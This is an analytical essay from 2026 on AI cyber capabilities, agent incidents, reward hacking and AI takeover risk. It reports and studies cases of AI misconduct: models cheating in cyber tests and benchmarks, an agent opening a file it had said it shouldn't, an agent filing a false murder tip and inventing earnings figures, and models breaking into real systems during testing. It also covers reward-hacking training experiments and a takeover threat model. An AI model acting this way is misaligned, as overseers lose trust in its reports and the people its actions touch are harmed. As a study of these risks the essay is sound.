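Early in 2026, the gap between knowing about cyberattacks and carrying them out looked fairly wide. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* summarised a safety report that reached this conclusion and research that found agents "brittle in long-horizon tasks".

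Part of that brittleness comes from the set-up around the model, and whoever controls the set-up can remove it. GPT-5.4 solved 5 Brainfuck problems without a workspace and 79 with one, and a single expert file raised agents' score on the flood task from 2% to 69%. An attacker can supply both. Developers also give models practice in debugging and running servers, which an intruder needs to do too.

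An attacker may not need reliability. If an attack works on 30% of tries and the attacker loses nothing by failing, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. A failure sets the attacker back when the victim notices it, so this applies best to targets that nobody is watching.

A company can withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far on a simulated network attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. But DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. For this kind of task, any safety margin that depends on keeping the best models behind a company's safeguards may last only months.

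The gap between describing and doing can also work against safety, because a model can state a safety rule and then break it. Channel 24's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* describes a Center for AI Safety test in which one of Anthropic's Opus models, after failing seven times to design a protein, found a file with another agent's finished calculations. The model wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy the file, then opened it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by a research institute that has long warned about AI, reports that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat while referring to it in their reasoning.

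Something similar may happen with refusals. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to harmful misuse when they operated a computer screen. Anthropic also reported that the models had knowingly given small amounts of help toward chemical weapons and other serious crimes. A developer who tests refusals only in conversation could miss such failures.

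### Testing dangerous skills in practice

Early government tests of AI models relied largely on questions. In one early round, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) asked several models more than 600 private, expert-written questions about chemistry and biology, and the models answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. The same models could solve simple cybersecurity challenges for high-school students but struggled with harder ones.

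A quiz is a reasonable test in fields where a model can only advise. In laboratory research, for example, a person still has to do the physical work, so good answers are most of what the model can contribute. In computing, an agent can do the whole job itself, but a quiz measures only whether it can describe how to do it.

Models have improved quickly on practical cyber tests. Their success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In 2025 a model also completed, for the first time, a task that calls for up to ten years' experience. The institute also tracks models' 80% time horizon, the length of cyber task they can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the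 institute estimated in November 2025 that this horizon doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by a wide margin.

Single tasks don't show whether an agent can sustain a long attack, so the institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. In its published comparisons, each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

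The UK AI Security Institute reports that in tests from 2026, a new version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of one range in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. The institute had tested an earlier version of the same model, so the improvement didn't require a new product launch. Tests from launch day may therefore be out of date.

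Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, which are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Still, an agent that never recovered from an error would have to get each of the 32 steps right 98.4% of the time to finish 60% of its runs. So Mythos Preview either was very accurate or repaired many of its own errors, and both are part of skill as defined here.

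The models may also earn some points by cheating. When the institute checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in its cyber tests, it found that all five had tried. The highest rate reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* was 14.1%, for GPT-5.4. A tester who only counts solved tasks would overestimate such a model's skill and underestimate the trouble it could cause.

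### A research paper's idea becomes an attack

Unlike a simulated network, HAWK had no solution that its designers knew. It was a proposed method for digital signatures, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. It was a candidate in a US government competition for methods that would withstand quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a cryptographic scheme that relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice could use it to attack HAWK, but they hadn't established whether finding it efficiently was possible. Several copies of Mythos Preview reviewed the literature, worked on the mathematics and ran computer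 experiments. One copy rejected the crucial idea too early. Another found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that it worked. The copies then wrote a program that carried out the whole attack.

This took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 worth of model use. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical. No working system used HAWK, and its designers withdrew it.

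A model with access to published papers turned a known conditional result into running code, in a field where its operator couldn't have done so alone. The earlier result shows that the literature had already pointed to the weak spot, and the model also needed tools, a lot of computing and some direction, but all of this could be bought.

Anthropic's second project, on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES, shows even better how easily the gap can close. At first Claude wouldn't seriously try, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. A researcher wrote that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need prompting. Claude then rewrote its own harness to look for new ideas, and within days it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. (The full cipher remains safe.) A single test that accepted the model's first answer would have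 greatly underestimated its ability.

People had trouble verifying attacks as quickly as Mythos produced them. Mythos developed the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because they could run it.

This was good news for defenders, because Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, before publishing, and nobody had to replace any software. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, argues that the competition worked as intended by exposing a weakness before anyone depended on the scheme. That is fair, but the outcome depends on who finds the flaw first. If the same skill were applied to a system already in use, defenders would have to race to repair it before attackers exploited it.

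### Unintended actions on real websites

In July 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips to the police. The model wrote a made-up tip, saying that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

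Anthropic had told the agent never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. The agent's false tip about the murder went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent submitted it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

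Anthropic published the case in October with others, including one in which Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. The company describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that an agent that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. According to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the company briefed the White House, notified the agencies and said it was changing its training. Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* adds that Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal but warns that the same behaviour could do far more damage as models grow more powerful.

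Haiku 4.5 solved only a quarter of the esoteric programming problems, even with a workspace. But filling in a form takes almost no skill, so its limited ability protected nobody. It lacked the judgement that a murder inquiry is the wrong place to try out a web form, though it might well have said so if somebody had asked.

Other incidents that summer did require skill. Mythos 5 and an unreleased Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). They could reach those systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A weak agent with the same connection would probably have failed to gain access.

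OpenAI's models also went beyond their instructions on ordinary work. One failed to find some earnings figures, so it invented them and attributed them to the source the user had asked for. A group of agents shared files through a public website although their task allowed only local files. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes these and four other cases.

### What incident counts leave out

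Incident reports rarely include the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened, so we usually can't calculate a rate from them. OpenAI warned that its six reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models". METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception, but the total number of jobs the agents did is unknown.

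The number of incidents found also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's first review covered more than 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three break-ins. That is about 1 in 47,000, but the rate means little because nobody has said how many of those tests had internet access. Anthropic reported that its automated search had also missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts.

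In September, News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) relayed an Axios report of a far larger total at OpenAI and Anthropic. That total included failed attempts and tests in which people were trying to make the models misbehave, and most cases had caused no known harm. An AI incident monitor at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, even lists the HAWK research as an incident or hazard, though nobody's system was compromised. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced regular disclosure in September 2026, which made more reports likely whether or not the models got worse.

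Monitoring all of a model's work gives better figures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview, in which the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. An agent may produce hundreds of responses per job, however. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and responses were independent, a job with 300 responses would have about a 3% chance of containing such an act. If the acts cluster in a few difficult jobs, the share of affected jobs is lower. The measured rate may also be too low, because the monitor can fail to recognise some of these acts.

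### When practice rewards cheating

A model can learn from practice to work around restrictions. Suppose a practice task has faulty tests that no correct solution can pass, and a model makes eight attempts. Seven are honest and fail, and one tampers with the record of results and passes. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the dishonest attempt is 0.875 above the average reward and each honest one is 0.125 below. The training update uses only these rewards, so it makes cheating more likely and honest work less likely. Yao and colleagues found faults in over 60% of the tasks in one public collection, though most of the faults don't make honest success impossible.

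Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst practice tasks they could find. The resulting model, which they named Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks. Like the normal model, it refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave in such cases too by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

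In a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, a model that learned to write insecure code also recommended theft and dangerous drugs. In Hacker Opus, by contrast, the bad habit stayed limited to grading. The two experiments used different training, so they can't settle how far cheating will spread. Even the narrower result gives some cause for concern, because plenty of real work comes with tests, targets and reviews that an agent might mistake for grading.

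Cheating isn't an inevitable result of practice, however. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took one. The highest rate, 13.9%, came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. (Practice isn't the only route to cheating, either, since documents about it had a small effect in the study by Hu and colleagues.)

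The most recent comparison, Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker from December 2026, measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. The table shows it beside two other tests from the same year.

| Test | Lowest rate (%) | Highest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman's benchmark, May | 0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9 (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| CheatBench, September | 48.2 (OpenAI's Astra) | 81.5 (Grok 4.6) |
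| Gray Swan's tracker, December | 0.8 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

In Gray Swan's results, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The best and worst models differed 78-fold, so developers evidently have a lot of influence over this behaviour.

No single figure can describe how honest a model is. An OpenAI model did best in both of the later tests, yet one rate was 60 times the other. The September model was an earlier version, but the tests also count different things. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, leaves a file containing the answer where the agent can find it and doesn't forbid using it, and some people would call opening it resourceful. The kind of task also mattered, with Claude Fable 5.1 cheating on 5% of CheatBench's games and all of its complex reports.

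TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as wanting cheating rates very close to zero, because agents meet such temptations many times a day. An agent that cheats at a rate of 0.8% per temptation has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 temptations. At 4.1%, the chance is over 98%. Ordinary work may tempt agents less than scenarios that testers designed to tempt them.

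### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano sees this pattern as the beginning of something much larger. He is one of the inventors of training from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. On 9 November 2026, in the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military.

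*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. AI is also starting to automate AI research, which could produce billions of agents that outperform the best people. If those agents came to treat human control as an obstacle to their scores, they might be able to remove it.

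In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of two models without their usual safeguards when the models left the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosted the answers. Christiano thinks an attempted takeover would follow nearly the same course. Two important differences, in his account, were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over.

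His argument needs the most support on those two missing things. Cheating on a test requires a model to pursue one score, while a takeover would require many agents to pursue an aim across months of varied work. Hacker Opus behaved well outside graded tasks, which is some evidence that models don't easily move from one to the other. His evidence on ability is stronger. He cites the past year's gains on freelance projects and progress in mathematics, which he thinks was greater in October 2026 than in the previous decade.

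Christiano says he has no quantitative model and that any number is a subjective opinion. He would put the risk at about 50% if developers built AI as fast as they could, but he hopes it will be much lower because they won't go that fast. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He also complains that companies hold the key evidence. He says three METR researchers spent weeks with Anthropic's private data and reached a similar conclusion about the speed of progress, but couldn't publish it.

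His forecast deserves attention because he has worked on the problem for a long time and knows how these models are trained, but there are no past takeovers to check it against. The case for caution doesn't depend on his number, because even a 4% chance would be far more risk than most people accept from other technologies.

### Reasons to expect less harm

The researcher K. Eric Drexler rejects the picture of a single AI that learns, acts and improves itself. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing* (AI Prospects), he points out that people call children intelligent for how fast they learn and adults for what they can do. The two always go together in humans, but AI developers can separate them by choosing the training data, training a model, testing it, and then releasing a version that stays fixed. They needn't release an update that goes wrong in testing. They can also divide a large task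 among many systems instead of giving one agent control of everything. Drexler accepts that powerful agents are possible and would create security problems, but he thinks other arrangements can do as much and are easier to manage.

Current practice partly supports his view. Models don't learn on the job, which Dwarkesh Patel finds so frustrating, but this is an advantage here because customers use the same model that testers examined.

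The separation is incomplete, though. An agent can save notes, skill files and code that testers haven't seen and that change what it does next, as Opus did with its Brainfuck library. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by acting, so it can do damage before its release if its training environment isn't isolated. The July break-ins happened during testing, which is supposed to catch such problems. Companies have also bought many agents, which suggests that customers find the alternatives less attractive than Drexler expected. His proposal is best read as a way developers could choose to work, with real safety benefits if they stick to it.

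Institutions adopt new technology slowly, which is another reason for calm. A hospital or a bank has to connect an agent to old systems, train staff, satisfy regulators and decide who pays when something goes wrong. Most won't give a new agent full access on its first day. Epoch AI's managers had good reason not to, since they would have rejected or revised everything the agents produced. Slow adoption gives people time to find faults while the stakes are small.

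This protects organisations that adopt AI slowly. It does less to reduce the risk from criminals, who need nobody's approval, or from AI companies, which use their own models long before customers do. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that the Hugging Face break-in involved models in a form never released to the public. Claude now writes over 80% of Anthropic's code, according to the same article, so a model that quietly altered experiments could affect its successors. Anthropic treats it as a distinct risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or with the results of safety research.

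Skill also prevents harm, because many accidents come from incompetence. An agent that can tell a duplicate invoice from a new one won't pay the same bill twice. In ShellBench, the strongest models broke fewer safety requirements than the weakest, though a stronger model didn't always break fewer than a weaker one. Anthropic tested models for destructive behaviour in programming, and in one test the testers supplied the start of the model's reply. According to hugobowne, Claude Opus 4.6 acted destructively 40% to 48% of the time in that test, and the more capable Mythos Preview did so 18% to 25% of the time. Anthropic also changed its safety training between the two models, so the drop can't be attributed to skill alone.

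The UK institute, however, found no link between how capable a model was and how readily it cheated, and its researchers attributed the differences between models to training, CyberScoop reports. When challenged, the models called their rule-breaking wrong less than half the time.

The number of accidents can rise even as the accident rate falls. Suppose agents now cause harm on 20 of 1,000 jobs, and better agents would cause harm on only 5 of every 1,000. If employers then give the better agents 10,000 jobs, the number of harmful jobs rises from 20 to 50. Some of the new jobs will also be ones that nobody would have trusted to the old agents.
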